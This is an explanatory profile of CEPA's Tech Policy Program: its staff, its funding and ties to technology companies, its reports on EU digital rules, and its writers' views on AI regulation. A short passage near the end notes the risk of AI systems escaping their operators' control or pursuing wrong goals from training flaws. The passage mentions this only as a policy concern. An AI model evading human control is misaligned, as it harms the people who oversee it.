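# The Digital Innovation Initiative of the Center for European Policy Analysis, now its Tech Policy Program

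## What the program is, who runs it and who pays for it

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) is a think tank in Washington that works to strengthen the alliance between the United States and Europe. Its technology program studies how the two sides make policy on the internet, artificial intelligence and related technologies, and argues that they should make it together. CEPA called the program the Digital Innovation Initiative until late 2024 and now calls it the Tech Policy Program. Most of its commentary appears in Bandwidth, an online journal. The program also publishes longer reports and holds conferences.

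CEPA is a fairly small organization, with 27 employees at the end of 2022, according to Intellispect, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax filings. In that year's filing, CEPA described three programs, on technology, defense and the resilience of democracies against authoritarian states. It is headquartered in Washington and has hubs in London and Brussels, according to its 2024 filing as given in Lucido's *Center for European Policy Analysis*, a profile on a site that compares nonprofits' pay.

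Two similar names belong to organizations other than CEPA. The German Marshall Fund, another think tank with a transatlantic mission, had a Digital Innovation and Democracy Initiative and announced two appointments to it (German Marshall Fund, 2020). The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) is a Brussels institute founded in 1983.

### The quarrel over European rules

The European Union has written more digital regulation than any other Western power, and the companies it regulates are mostly American. According to NGO research reported by Euronews (2025), seven of the ten biggest spenders on technology lobbying in Brussels were American companies: Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm, Google and Intel.

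The program's work often deals with four EU laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for the largest online platforms to stop them from treating smaller rivals or their own users unfairly. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out how online platforms must handle illegal content and other risks, such as foreign meddling in elections. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It places minimal duties on most systems and strict ones on uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and it bans a few practices.

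These rules have become a diplomatic problem as well as a commercial one. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, warned at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that Meta would enlist President Trump's help if it felt Brussels was treating it unfairly, as Fortune (2025) reported. The European Commission has meanwhile made some concessions. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to existing digital laws, delayed the AI Act and weakened GDPR protections, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*.

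A think tank that wants the alliance to hold together has an obvious interest in calming this dispute. It also has to decide which side should change its position, and who pays for its work is relevant to that decision.

### From Digital Innovation Initiative to Tech Policy Program

The program's exact launch date is unclear, but it was running by the summer of 2022. On July 13, William Echikson, then its acting director, moderated an online discussion of a CEPA report on digital policy in Denmark, France, Italy and Poland, according to CEPA's invitation. In its tax filing for that year, CEPA said the program's purpose was to "advocate for transatlantic unity on digital regulation" and to keep democracies ahead in innovation.

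CEPA (2024) was still using the old name on October 8, 2024, when it announced that a former member of the European Parliament was joining the "Digital Innovation Initiative". The program's web page, CEPA's *Tech Policy Program*, had the new name by December 24, so the name changed between those dates.

In the mission statement that came with the new name, CEPA argues that technology is "defining the future of geopolitics", so the United States and Europe must agree on a common approach to keep their competitive edge. The statement lists AI, data security, encryption, emerging technologies and export controls, which are government limits on selling sensitive technology abroad. It does not name regulation, the only subject in the 2022 description. That may reflect drafting more than strategy, since the earlier description comes from a tax form and this one from a web page, but the program's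 recent hiring also suggests a shift away from regulation. CEPA promises to pursue its aim by "engaging key stakeholders from governments, industry, and the broad policy community", which means it treats technology companies as participants in its work as well as subjects of it. The wording was the same in August 2026.

When CEPA announced the launch of CEPA Europe in Brussels, it called the technology program, then still named the Digital Innovation Initiative, the "anchor" of its presence in the city and put Echikson in charge of the effort. CEPA planned to bring policymakers and business leaders together while the EU and the United States worked out their rules. Its defense program was to operate from both Brussels and London.

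### Staff and fellows

Ronan Murphy directs the program. His background is in business rather than government or academic research. CEPA describes him as an Irish entrepreneur who founded Cloda, a conversational commerce company, and ran a software development firm, after starting his career managing technical and compliance projects for financial institutions. Alina Polyakova is CEPA's president and chief executive. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's profile *Alina Polyakova*, she was the founding director of a Brookings Institution project on democracy and emerging technology, and before that she directed research on Europe at the Atlantic Council.

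CEPA's team page, *Tech Policy Program*, listed 28 people in August 2026. Besides Polyakova and her chief of staff, it listed the program's own staff of five: a senior researcher, a senior program officer, two assistants and Murphy. The other 21 were fellows, including 14 senior fellows and one distinguished fellow, James Lewis.

That ratio matters for interpreting the program's publications. A nonresident fellow is an outside expert who writes and speaks under a think tank's name without working there full time, usually alongside another job. The think tank gets expertise and reach for little money, and the fellow gets a platform. But a nonresident fellow's article is a poor guide to the institution's position, and the fellow may have an employer or clients with a stake in the subject. CEPA's team page does not mark which fellows are nonresident. It lists Echikson as a senior fellow and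 editor of Bandwidth, though his CEPA biography lists him as a nonresident senior fellow.

Echikson has represented the program in public longer than anyone else. He began as a foreign correspondent in Europe and wrote for the *Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune* and *BusinessWeek*, among others. He then spent six and a half years at Google, where he ran public relations for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He lives in Brussels and holds American and Belgian citizenship.

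Reinhard Bütikofer, who joined in October 2024, led the German Greens before sitting in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2024. CEPA wanted him for his knowledge of EU relations with China and Taiwan, transatlantic technology trade and the EU's green transition. He is not on the 2026 list. Of the 24 people on the December 2024 page, 17 were still listed in August 2026, along with 11 newcomers.

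Two of the newcomers, Lewis and Laura Galante, came from American national security. CEPA (2026) announced them on May 1, together with a former NATO intelligence official who joined the defense program. Lewis is a former diplomat. CEPA credits him with drafting the first comprehensive national strategy for cybersecurity and helping to draft the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Galante was the US intelligence community's cyber executive from 2022 to 2025 and reported to the Director of National Intelligence. Polyakova said she wanted CEPA to be "the go-to resource on technology and national security policy", a different focus from digital regulation.

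CEPA's board of directors is legally responsible for the organization. A separate International Leadership Council advises CEPA but has no legal responsibility for it. ProPublica's *Center For European Policy Analysis*, a page in its database of nonprofit tax filings, lists officers back to 2013, with Laurence Hirsch as board chair throughout.

### What the accounts show

Gifts and grants fund CEPA, and they made up all of its revenue in 2023. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica for the years through 2023 and, for 2024, from Kindora's *Center for European Policy Analysis*, another profile based on tax filings.

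| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 2021 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 2022 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 2023 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 2024 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Revenue has grown to nearly five times its 2011 level of about $1.1 million. The drop in 2023 is probably due in part to the way American nonprofits record grants. They generally count a grant that covers several years as revenue in the year when the donor commits the money. At the end of 2022 CEPA had net assets of $3.1 million, of which donors had tied $2.8 million to particular purposes or periods. Spending such money a year later produces a deficit on paper.

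The filings do not list the technology program's costs separately. By Lucido's figures, its director earned about $155,000 in 2024, close to the $159,000 and $167,000 earned by his counterparts in the other two programs, which suggests that the three programs have similar standing.

The donors are harder to identify. Under American law, a public charity such as CEPA reports its large donors to the tax authorities, but the public copy of the filing omits their names. Private foundations must publish the grants they make, so anyone can trace their gifts through the foundations' own records. A company's gift becomes public only if the company or the charity discloses it.

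*Center for European Policy Analysis*, an entry in Grantable's database for grant seekers, lists $9.4 million in grants to CEPA from nine grantmakers between 2020 and 2024. That total is probably too high because it includes the same payments from the Hirsch Family Foundation, which shares its name with CEPA's chairman, twice in 2023 and 2024. Without the repeats, the foundation's share falls from $5.0 million to about $3.6 million, and the overall total falls to about $8 million. The foundation is still the largest giver, followed by the Poses Family Foundation with $1.6 million and the Smith Richardson Foundation with $1.0 million.

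The smaller donors are politically mixed. They include the Sarah Scaife Foundation, a long-standing funder of conservative causes, and the Foundation to Promote Open Society, part of George Soros's philanthropic network. Most of the grants are for general support, and none of the listed purposes mentions technology. The latest large foundation grant, which Carnegie Corporation's *Center for European Policy Analysis* (2026) dates to June 2026, does not mention it either. That three-year grant pays for a coalition of European civil society groups against disinformation and other hostile activity.

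The center also receives government money. Granted AI's *Center For European Policy Analysis*, a similar database, lists 25 State Department awards worth $2.35 million and two Defense Department awards worth $343,000, without specifying the period they cover.

The 2022 figures show roughly how much all this leaves unexplained. CEPA took in $5.7 million in contributions that year, including $413,000 in government grants. The foundation grants that Grantable lists for 2022 total $2.4 million. The remaining $2.9 million or so, about half, must have come from individuals, companies and any foundations the database missed. The match is imperfect, since a foundation may pay in one year what CEPA booked in another, but a gap that large could easily include substantial corporate donations.

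### Ties to technology companies

CEPA openly acknowledges such donors, thanking "individuals, corporations, foundations, and governments" in its statement on its supporters. The best evidence of funding from a particular company comes from Google, which publishes a yearly list of the outside groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US policy team. The 2025 edition, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, includes CEPA but gives no amounts. It names hundreds of groups, from the Brookings Institution and the American Civil Liberties Union to local chambers of commerce, so CEPA's inclusion shows that Google pays it something but very little about how much.

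The evidence for the other large companies is weaker. Liberty Nation, a partisan American site hostile to CEPA, reported in 2025 that CEPA's list of supporters for that fiscal year included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It also reported that Apple, Google and the arms maker Lockheed Martin had sponsored the CEPA Forum, its annual conference, in 2024. Google's disclosure confirms its place on the list of supporters. The other four names are plausible, and a site attacking CEPA had little reason to invent a list that readers could check, but they rest on that one article.

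Two personal ties are firmer. Echikson, who edits the journal in which the program publishes most of its commentary, used to run Google's communications in three regions. Molly Montgomery, a policy director at Meta, was an unpaid member of CEPA's board in 2023. Neither tie shows that a company shaped an article. People often move between journalism, industry and think tanks, and a former Google executive may know better than most where Google's arguments are weak. Montgomery's seat seems more significant, because a board member has formal authority over CEPA, whose program writes about Meta's regulators.

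CEPA also says openly what sponsors can expect from its events. In its appeal for the 2026 Honors Gala, an awards dinner, it offers them "the ability to access critical policy conversations with senior policymakers", and the top tier includes an exclusive chance to present on stage. Such benefits are normal among Washington think tanks, and they mean that a company may get good value for its money without any influence over research.

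### Whether the money matters

The fullest case that it does comes from SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinational companies. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* argues that the large technology companies built a network of think tanks, trade associations and consultancies to repeat the message in Brussels that regulation kills innovation. It cites a leaked Google memo with a plan to "reset the political narrative" by mobilizing academics, think tanks and transatlantic allies. It also cites a Google-funded report by the European Centre for International Political Economy, which predicted that the EU's platform rules would cost two million jobs, a claim that a former chief competition economist of the Commission quickly rejected. SOMO's discussion of think tanks does not cover CEPA, but a transatlantic think tank with Google among its donors fits the memo's description of an ally.

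The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that several of the same companies support, called SOMO's charge "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and an attack on the author rather than the argument. ITIF said that it would have reached the same conclusions without the money and that it has criticized technology companies too.

SOMO's main point would stand even if ITIF is entirely right about that. SOMO accepts that each think tank may believe what it writes. It argues that companies give to people who already agree with them, and that those people can then afford more staff and events. Policymakers therefore hear their view more often than they otherwise would, even if no author changes what they write. The sums are large enough for this to matter. The Good Lobby, a Brussels group that campaigns for fairer lobbying, reports that at least €115 million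 of roughly €350 million in funding for think tanks working on EU policy came from American sources.

Funders also influence think tanks in cruder ways. Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* reports that the Center for a New American Security took $250,000 from the United Arab Emirates in 2016 for a study of drone exports. Its chief executive sent the Emirati ambassador the proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The same article reports that 30 of the top 75 American foreign policy think tanks disclose no donors. If Liberty Nation described CEPA's donor list correctly, CEPA discloses more than those 30.

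Think tanks usually answer such worries with a written policy. CEPA's articles carry a note that the opinions are the author's alone and that CEPA keeps to a strict policy of intellectual independence. Under the Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy*, for example, the Council takes no institutional positions, its publications represent only their authors' views, and donors must accept that it keeps control of content and conclusions. Rules like these would prohibit an exchange like the one with the Emirati ambassador, but they don't address selection, which happens before a donor signs anything.

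So the only real test for CEPA is to compare what its writers argue with what its donors want, and even the hostile evidence is mixed. Liberty Nation complained that CEPA is too fond of European regulation. It mainly cited a March 2025 article in which Anda Bologa, the program's senior researcher, defended the DSA against the charge of censorship, a month after Meta's policy chief had threatened to seek the president's help against Brussels. Similarly, Google's list includes Access Now, a digital rights group that, by SOMO's own account, criticized industry's dominance of the expert group that advised the Commission on AI. Companies evidently do fund some work they dislike. But a single article defending the DSA is weak evidence about a program with 21 fellows, and a donor that wants to be heard on AI rules may not much mind if the program disagrees with it about speech.

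## Journal, policy tracker, reports and events

CEPA published 30 articles in Bandwidth, the program's online journal, between July 29 and October 1, 2026, a little over three a week. The articles are opinion and analysis, often 500 to 1,500 words long, and readers can sign up to get them by email.

Bandwidth is closer to a group blog than to an academic journal, because nearly all its writers come from the program itself. The site Lightnews has collected social media posts from July to October 2025 that promote the program's articles. The posts name 14 authors, 13 of whom were on the program's team page in August 2026, including two assistants and the chief of staff.

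Bandwidth's subjects have changed quickly. Of the 30 articles that CEPA published between December 15, 2025, and February 20, 2026, ten dealt with rules for online platforms, internet traffic or data, though four of those belonged to a single series. Of the 30 articles up to October 1, only two did, and about half concerned AI. Bandwidth follows the news, so two short periods don't prove much, but the change fits the program's recent hiring of people from American national security.

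CEPA's *Transatlantic Tech Policy Tracker* is a searchable collection of business and policy news from the start of 2020 onward, on subjects from antitrust and telecommunications to AI. CEPA urges people on social media to visit it every week. The tracker covers the whole life of both the DSA and the DMA, which the European Commission proposed in December 2020. It suits an official, lobbyist or journalist who needs to know what happened and when. The program's reports and maps are a better guide to where each country stands.

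### Reports on European digital rules

In July 2022, a few months after EU negotiators settled the DMA and the DSA, the program published *Divided Digital Europe*, a study of how four member states approached such laws. Annabelle Chapman, a journalist, wrote the profile of Poland, and Janna Brancolini, then a fellow of the program, wrote on Italy. Jan Høst Schmidt of Think Tank Europa covered Denmark, and Aurelien Portuese of ITIF covered France. Each profile describes the country's internet infrastructure and online businesses, then its position on the main policy questions. The profiles are expert essays and do not use a common scoring system.

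| Country | Making online marketplaces liable for products sold on them | Limits on online speech | AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | For | Against | Light, with few uses off-limits |
| France | Open to compromise | For strict limits | Stricter |
| Italy | Open to compromise, but against broad liability | For controls on propaganda and extremism | Stricter |
| Poland | Against | Against almost all | Refused to back a text on AI and human rights that mentioned "gender" equality |

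Some of these positions were unexpected. Denmark, a free-trading country, led the push to make marketplaces liable because it has a long tradition of consumer protection. Poland, home to the large marketplace Allegro, opposed it. France, which has some of Europe's strictest labor laws, resisted a proposal to classify most drivers for Uber and similar platforms as employees.

The four governments also differed over digital sovereignty, the aim of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology suppliers. France wanted subsidies and a European cloud with a smaller role for American companies, and Danish critics saw this as protectionism. All four supported the GDPR, but Italy and France, along with Germany, wanted their own regulators in charge of enforcing it. The existing system left enforcement mainly to Ireland and Luxembourg, where Google, Facebook and Amazon had their European headquarters.

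Despite its title, the study concludes that Europeans mostly agreed on regulating large technology companies and disagreed on the details. It therefore advises Washington not to try to "divide and conquer Europe on digital policy". That judgment has held up well, since the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act all became law. The AI Act did so only in 2024, however, and the study had predicted it by the end of 2022.

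The study has several weaknesses. It leaves out Germany, the largest member state, and Ireland, the most important enforcer. The introduction describes Danes as supporting billions in European technology subsidies, while the Danish profile calls the country skeptical of generous subsidies. The study also wrongly lists blasphemy among the things France outlaws. Portuese's chapter mixes description with advocacy, warning that pursuing digital sovereignty could lead France to "digital decadence". Some of ITIF's corporate donors would lose business if France achieved that sovereignty.

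CEPA's *Injecting Security into European Tech Policy*, a series from when the EU was still adopting the AI Act, is much harder on Brussels. The EU leaves national security to NATO and the member states, and the series argues that EU technology laws have therefore passed without proper security vetting. Its examples include the restrictions on the largest American companies and cybersecurity rules that could have pushed American cloud providers out of Europe. The institutional gap is real, but security is also a convenient objection for a company that dislikes a competition rule, so the strength of the argument depends on the specific risks the series identifies.

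In November 2025, Bandwidth published a more constructive series on the same problem. It covered the DMA's interoperability rules, which require the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with theirs. According to CEPA's summary of the third part, open access and secure design are contradictory, "but there are ways both can co-exist".

### Maps of privacy and child safety laws

In August 2025 CEPA published *Mapping the Brussels Effect: The GDPR Goes Global*, an interactive map by Ronan Murphy, the program's director. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, through companies that apply them everywhere or governments that copy them. The map deals with governments that copy the GDPR. Two Yale students did the research, using statutes, law firms' guides and sometimes the blogs of companies that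 sell compliance services.

Governments have a strong incentive to copy the GDPR because the EU lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protections it considers equivalent to its own, a status it calls adequacy. South Korea, one of the clearest cases on the map, amended its privacy law in 2020, gave a single commission all enforcement powers, and won an adequacy ruling as a result.

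The map has entries for 69 countries, which overstates the GDPR's reach. They include the EU's 27 members, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which apply the GDPR as members of the European Economic Area. The rest are 38 other countries and the United States, which has no national privacy law but has entries for 21 states.

Murphy gives no rule for when a law is similar enough to the GDPR to count. The entries compare each law with the GDPR on points such as consent, the right to correct or delete data, and the regulator's independence, but a country can fall short on most of these and still appear on the map. Egypt has a law but no regulator to enforce it. Russia's law lacks several of the GDPR's central protections. Ukraine had only a draft of its new law. Australia's main privacy act dates from 1988, three decades before the GDPR took effect, and Murphy contrasts its approach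 with Europe's.

A stricter count would keep only the countries whose entries link the European model to a law or amendment passed since 2016, when the EU adopted the GDPR. That leaves between 20 and 25, which is still a lot of countries for one regulation to influence. Some, such as Sri Lanka and Kenya, followed it openly. In other cases the motive is a guess, as when Murphy writes that access to the EU market "most likely" inspired Rwanda's law.

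The American entries show a more indirect influence. California passed its law in 2018, just after the GDPR took effect, and most of the other states copied California. Their laws typically let people opt out of the sale of their data, while Murphy describes the GDPR as requiring consent first. That description is a simplification, because consent is one of six legal grounds on which a company may use personal data under the GDPR.

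CEPA's *Mapping the Spread of Child Safety Rules* (2026) applies the same format to age limits and other protections for children online. Senior program officer Jenna Presta published it in April with research by four interns, and updated it in June and September. It covers 66 countries and the EU. Presta calls them a "representative selection" but doesn't explain how she chose them, and 36 of the 66 countries are in Europe. The map therefore can't show what share of the world's governments favor restrictions.

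The tracker's entries also range from laws in force to a minister's remarks. Only six of the 66 countries had adopted national age limits that bar children from major platforms: Australia, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. France's parliament passed a ban for under-15s in July 2026, but the Constitutional Council ruled in August that it would infringe minors' freedom of expression. Most of the other entries describe bills, promises or milder measures such as parental controls. A few are out of date. After the September update, India's entry still listed a draft law as expected in the summer of 2026.

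The map is better on context. Presta notes where a government already censors the internet heavily, as in Gabon and Vietnam, which matters because a system for checking users' ages can also help a state identify them. She reports that companies have deactivated more than 4.5 million accounts under Australia's ban, but that the official in charge of it conceded that harm had not yet fallen. One of Meta's policy directors sat on CEPA's board in 2023, but the American entry still covers two jury verdicts against the company and its agreement to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle a child safety lawsuit.

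The EU has followed others on this issue. Australia's ban took effect in December 2025, while Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a proposal to ban social media for under-13s across the EU only in September 2026. Bandwidth's articles have been less neutral than the map. One in January 2026 called the move to restrict teenagers' access "a mistake", and in August 2025 Elly Rostoum, a senior fellow, argued that Britain's Online Safety Act was sending teenagers "down risky rabbit holes".

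### Disagreements over platform rules

Two months after Murphy's map appeared, Nicklas Lundblad, a nonresident senior fellow in the program, attacked the idea behind it, the Brussels effect. Lundblad, who previously led public policy work at Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind, called it a "pernicious and destructive meme" in *Europe Didn't Always Preach Regulation*. He argued that it encourages Europeans to treat regulation as their main export and to see their continent as old, slow and fearful.

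His evidence is historical. In the mid-1990s a group of experts under the European commissioner Martin Bangemann wrote a report that welcomed the internet. The group's main worry was that some Europeans would not get access. In 2000 the EU gave online platforms broad protection from liability for what their users post, much as American law did. Lundblad argues that Europe turned to regulation only around 2010, when it "lost confidence in its own abilities to innovate".

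This shows that Europe has not always favored heavy regulation, but the contrast is too simple, because the EU adopted its first data protection directive in 1995, at the height of the optimism that Lundblad describes. In his account, Europe lost confidence before it turned to heavy regulation, which undermines the usual complaint that regulation killed European innovation. If he is right, cutting rules might not restore that confidence.

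Fiona Alexander's four-part series, published from January 20 to 23, 2026, examines network fees, which telecom operators want large websites to pay for the traffic they send. The operators argue that a few companies cause a disproportionate share of the traffic and should help pay for the networks. One study they commissioned proposed payments of €20 billion a year.

Alexander, a nonresident senior fellow, calls this "an idea in search of a problem" in the first part, *Network Fees*. She makes three main points against it in the last part, *The Resurrection of Network Fees*. Customers request the data and have already paid their operator to deliver it. Carrying more traffic costs little: the consultancy Analysys Mason found that operators' network costs rose by 3% between 2018 and 2021 while traffic rose by more than 160%. And in South Korea, which introduced such fees in 2016, another consultancy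 reported higher prices, slower connections and less investment, as content providers moved their traffic to Taiwan and Japan.

Both sides commissioned work from Analysys Mason, so its figures warrant some caution, and South Korea is only one case. BEREC, the body of European telecom regulators, provides stronger support. It saw no fundamental change in traffic growth and warned that fees carried various risks for the internet.

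The threat may have been smaller than the series suggests. The Commission proposed its new telecom law on January 21, a day after the first part appeared, and the text contained no network fees, according to Agence Europe's *With Digital Networks Act, European Commission definitively abandons introduction of "network fees"*. Alexander answers that the proposal includes a voluntary arbitration procedure between operators and websites, which negotiators could make mandatory, and that regulators could then use it to impose payments. That is possible, but it depends on changes the Commission did not propose. The EU had also promised in its July 2025 trade deal with the United States not to adopt such fees.

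Her position suits Google and the other large platforms, which would otherwise have to pay. But she had defended it for the American government since 2000, when she represented the United States at an International Telecommunication Union conference. No donor had to persuade her, which is the pattern SOMO describes.

Anda Bologa's *Are Europe's Speech Rules Censorship?*, which Liberty Nation attacked, argues that the DSA is not censorship because it does not require platforms to remove lawful content. Platforms must take down illegal material once someone has identified it, and must assess and reduce wider risks such as disinformation, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Bologa concedes that platforms may delete "edgy but lawful content" to avoid an investigation, but she points to safeguards that require them to justify their decisions, publish reports on removals and let users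 appeal.

Liberty Nation left out both the concession and the safeguards. It said she argued that forcing private companies to restrict speech is different from government censorship, but she doesn't make that claim. It was also careless with a second CEPA article, in which William Echikson described the DSA as a turning point away from "unbridled Internet freedom". Liberty Nation quoted this accurately once, then repeated it in quotation marks without "unbridled".

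Bologa writes that the DSA tackles "illegal or demonstrably harmful activity", and Liberty Nation's attack makes one good point in asking who decides what is harmful. Disinformation is often legal, so a duty to reduce it puts pressure on lawful speech even if no official orders a removal. The real disagreement is whether that pressure amounts to censorship, and Bologa's assurance that lawful speech remains lawful doesn't settle it. She also wants early fines or interim orders during elections because ordinary investigations are too slow, but faster penalties would give platforms more reason to delete too much.

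Bologa worried that enforcement would stall, as it had under the GDPR. This looked less likely by 2026, when CEPA's *Technology and Innovation* page featured an article with the summary "Big fines are now coming thick and fast from Brussels."

Bandwidth has supported modest changes to the GDPR. When the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus in November 2025, one headline read "Yes to Simplification, No to Deregulation". A December article called the planned privacy changes useful but "far from a radical overhaul".

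### Events and working groups

The program's events have grown from online panels into conferences. On May 19, 2021, CEPA and the Delphi Economic Forum held *Geopolitics of Technology*, a one-hour discussion of the growing transatlantic divide over digital policy. The speakers were Alina Polyakova, former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, Google's head of government affairs for Europe Annette Kroeber-Riel, and Greek member of the European Parliament Eva Kaili. Ryan Heath of Politico moderated. The panel for the online launch of *Divided Digital Europe* in July 2022 consisted of the study's four authors and included no outside critic.

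According to Liberty Nation, CEPA held its first technology conference in 2024 as part of the CEPA Forum. It brought the format to Brussels on June 5, 2025, with what CEPA (2025) called the "inaugural" Europe Tech & Security Conference, which also marked CEPA's twentieth anniversary. The conference lasted one morning and dealt as much with weapons as with regulation. It had two onstage interviews and two panels, one on autonomous systems in warfare and the other on Europe's technology and security priorities.

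The agenda published by CEPA lists no sponsors. Karan Bhatia, Google's head of government affairs and public policy, gave the keynote. He was also a member of CEPA's advisory body, the International Leadership Council, and Google was among the donors. Of the nine speakers, not counting moderators, four came from companies: Google, Airbus, the drone software maker Auterion and the cybersecurity firm Zscaler. One came from the European Commission. None represented a consumer or digital rights group, although the city has many.

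The annual conference on October 9, 2025, had a similar mix. CEPA listed speakers from Amazon, Airbus and the weapons maker Anduril, along with the Democratic congresswoman Chrissy Houlahan and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, who received that year's CEPA leadership award. For 2026, CEPA partnered with the Swedish embassy on a half-day conference in Washington on October 8. The program for CEPA's *Steel and Silicon* (2026) focused on AI sovereignty, "secure Western AI stacks" and investment in defense innovation, and the featured speakers included members of Congress Lori Trahan and Don Beyer.

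The program has no documented working group that meets regularly on a particular issue. The only comparable body is the "special initiative" of International Leadership Council members that produced CEPA's *Tech 2030* (2025), a plan for US-European cooperation.

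## What its writers argue about AI

Most of Bandwidth's articles on AI give one person's view. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), published on September 21, is the closest to a collective view. Its nine writers include the program's director, Ronan Murphy, and Bandwidth's editor, William Echikson. They expected Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to discuss AI when they met in Washington, but to agree on little.

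### Whether to slow AI down

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 employees signed it, according to Fortune (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They turned to government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Each company therefore keeps going even if all of them would rather slow down, a position that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma.

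Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He warned of losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption.

Bandwidth published the opposite case, *AI: Let's Not Pause Progress*, on October 1. According to CEPA's summary, "pacing or banning" AI development "involves risks" and "could forgo benefits". The title's conclusion follows only if those risks and lost benefits outweigh the danger of continuing at full speed.

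The first two steps are largely undisputed. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which is a strong argument against delay. He also accepts that if careful developers hold back entirely, authoritarian powers may end up controlling AI. But he wants a slower pace, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast". Slowing down in this way would sacrifice much less of AI's benefit than a ban would, so an argument against both is probably weaker against pacing.

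Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveying AI experts about the future of their field, would go further than Amodei and stop dangerous AI development. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) disputes the third step. She argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" next to the stakes of regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules will mostly slow things down, which she counts as the same kind of mistake as regulating too much. She also thinks a stop is very unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about a technology that useful. She compares people who fear it would to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again.

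If Grace is right about restarting, a pause mostly delays the benefits of AI. Even so, people will die of diseases that AI might have cured sooner. She may also be too confident about restarting, because several countries turned away from nuclear power for decades. Her claim about the stakes depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and anyone who thinks one is very unlikely will reject her conclusion without making a logical error.

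The two sides also disagree about China. If Lewis and colleagues are right that Washington and Beijing will agree on little, an American slowdown would give China time to catch up. This is probably the best argument against a long pause, but it is weaker against a short one, since a delay shorter than the American lead would not by itself put China ahead.

On November 30, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had disclosed a training delay in a sequel to his September essay. If Anthropic chose that delay for safety, a company can slow down somewhat on its own, although one delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a lasting change of pace.

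### Severe risks

How much delay is justified depends on how serious the dangers are. Bandwidth's writers have covered the misuse of AI fairly often. In the summer of 2026 alone, CEPA published articles on AI and biological weapons, AI-powered cyberattacks, and Russia's use of Chinese AI to spread lies about the war in Ukraine. An article in January described how a Moscow-based "news" network was feeding propaganda into Western chatbots.

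The writers tend to doubt the proposed remedies for AI's dangers more than the dangers themselves. The August 31 article on biological weapons dismissed calls for an international agreement on AI's role in making them as "disconnected from reality". An August 17 article called AI's effect on cybersecurity "the same policy challenge as before", but with less time to deal with it. After a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, a third article warned that a rush to judgment could cripple cyber defense. When the writers recommend something, it is usually cooperation between governments and companies. *What Counts as Safe AI?* (August 26) observed that governments were struggling to agree on safety standards while companies and their customers went ahead without them.

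Loss of human control gets far less attention. None of the 60 Bandwidth articles in CEPA's listings for the winter of 2025–26 and the late summer of 2026 has a headline or one-line summary that mentions an AI system escaping its operators' control. Some of the articles may discuss it further down, and the program may have covered it at other times, so this search doesn't prove that the program ignores the subject. The absence is still surprising, because in that period the head of a leading AI company named loss of control among his reasons for slowing down.

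The article that comes closest to addressing the worry about control, from August 28, criticizes people for treating AI tools as if they had personalities. According to its summary, AI errors "come from faulty code or a lack of standards, not intent". That is a sensible warning about chatbots, but it doesn't remove the worry. A system that pursues the wrong goal because of a flaw in its training can do a lot of damage whether or not the flaw counts as intent.

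### How to apply the AI Act

Europe's AI Act already deals with some of these dangers. It puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Makers of the most capable models must test them for severe risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models only, safety and security.

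As of December 2026, the Act is taking effect in stages. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk uses by more than a year but did not change the main duties on general-purpose models.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices |
| August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine those makers |
| December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement |
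| August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Duties on high-risk AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices |

Anda Bologa discussed the postponement while it was still only an idea, in an article on whether Europe should pause the Act. She wrote that Europe had bet that the world's first AI law would set global rules, and now had to choose between holding firm and pausing to concentrate on innovation. She didn't pick a side, writing that "neither path offers certainty," but she argued that a pause would be credible only if it required visible progress on making the law work, because critics would otherwise see it as a concession to industry.

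Another article from that time made a stronger case for delay. CEPA reported that nobody was quite sure which applications the law would treat as high-risk, and so expose to extensive liability. It added that a movement to pause the Act for a few years was growing, though "no decision has been made so far". The Digital Omnibus has since made that statement out of date.

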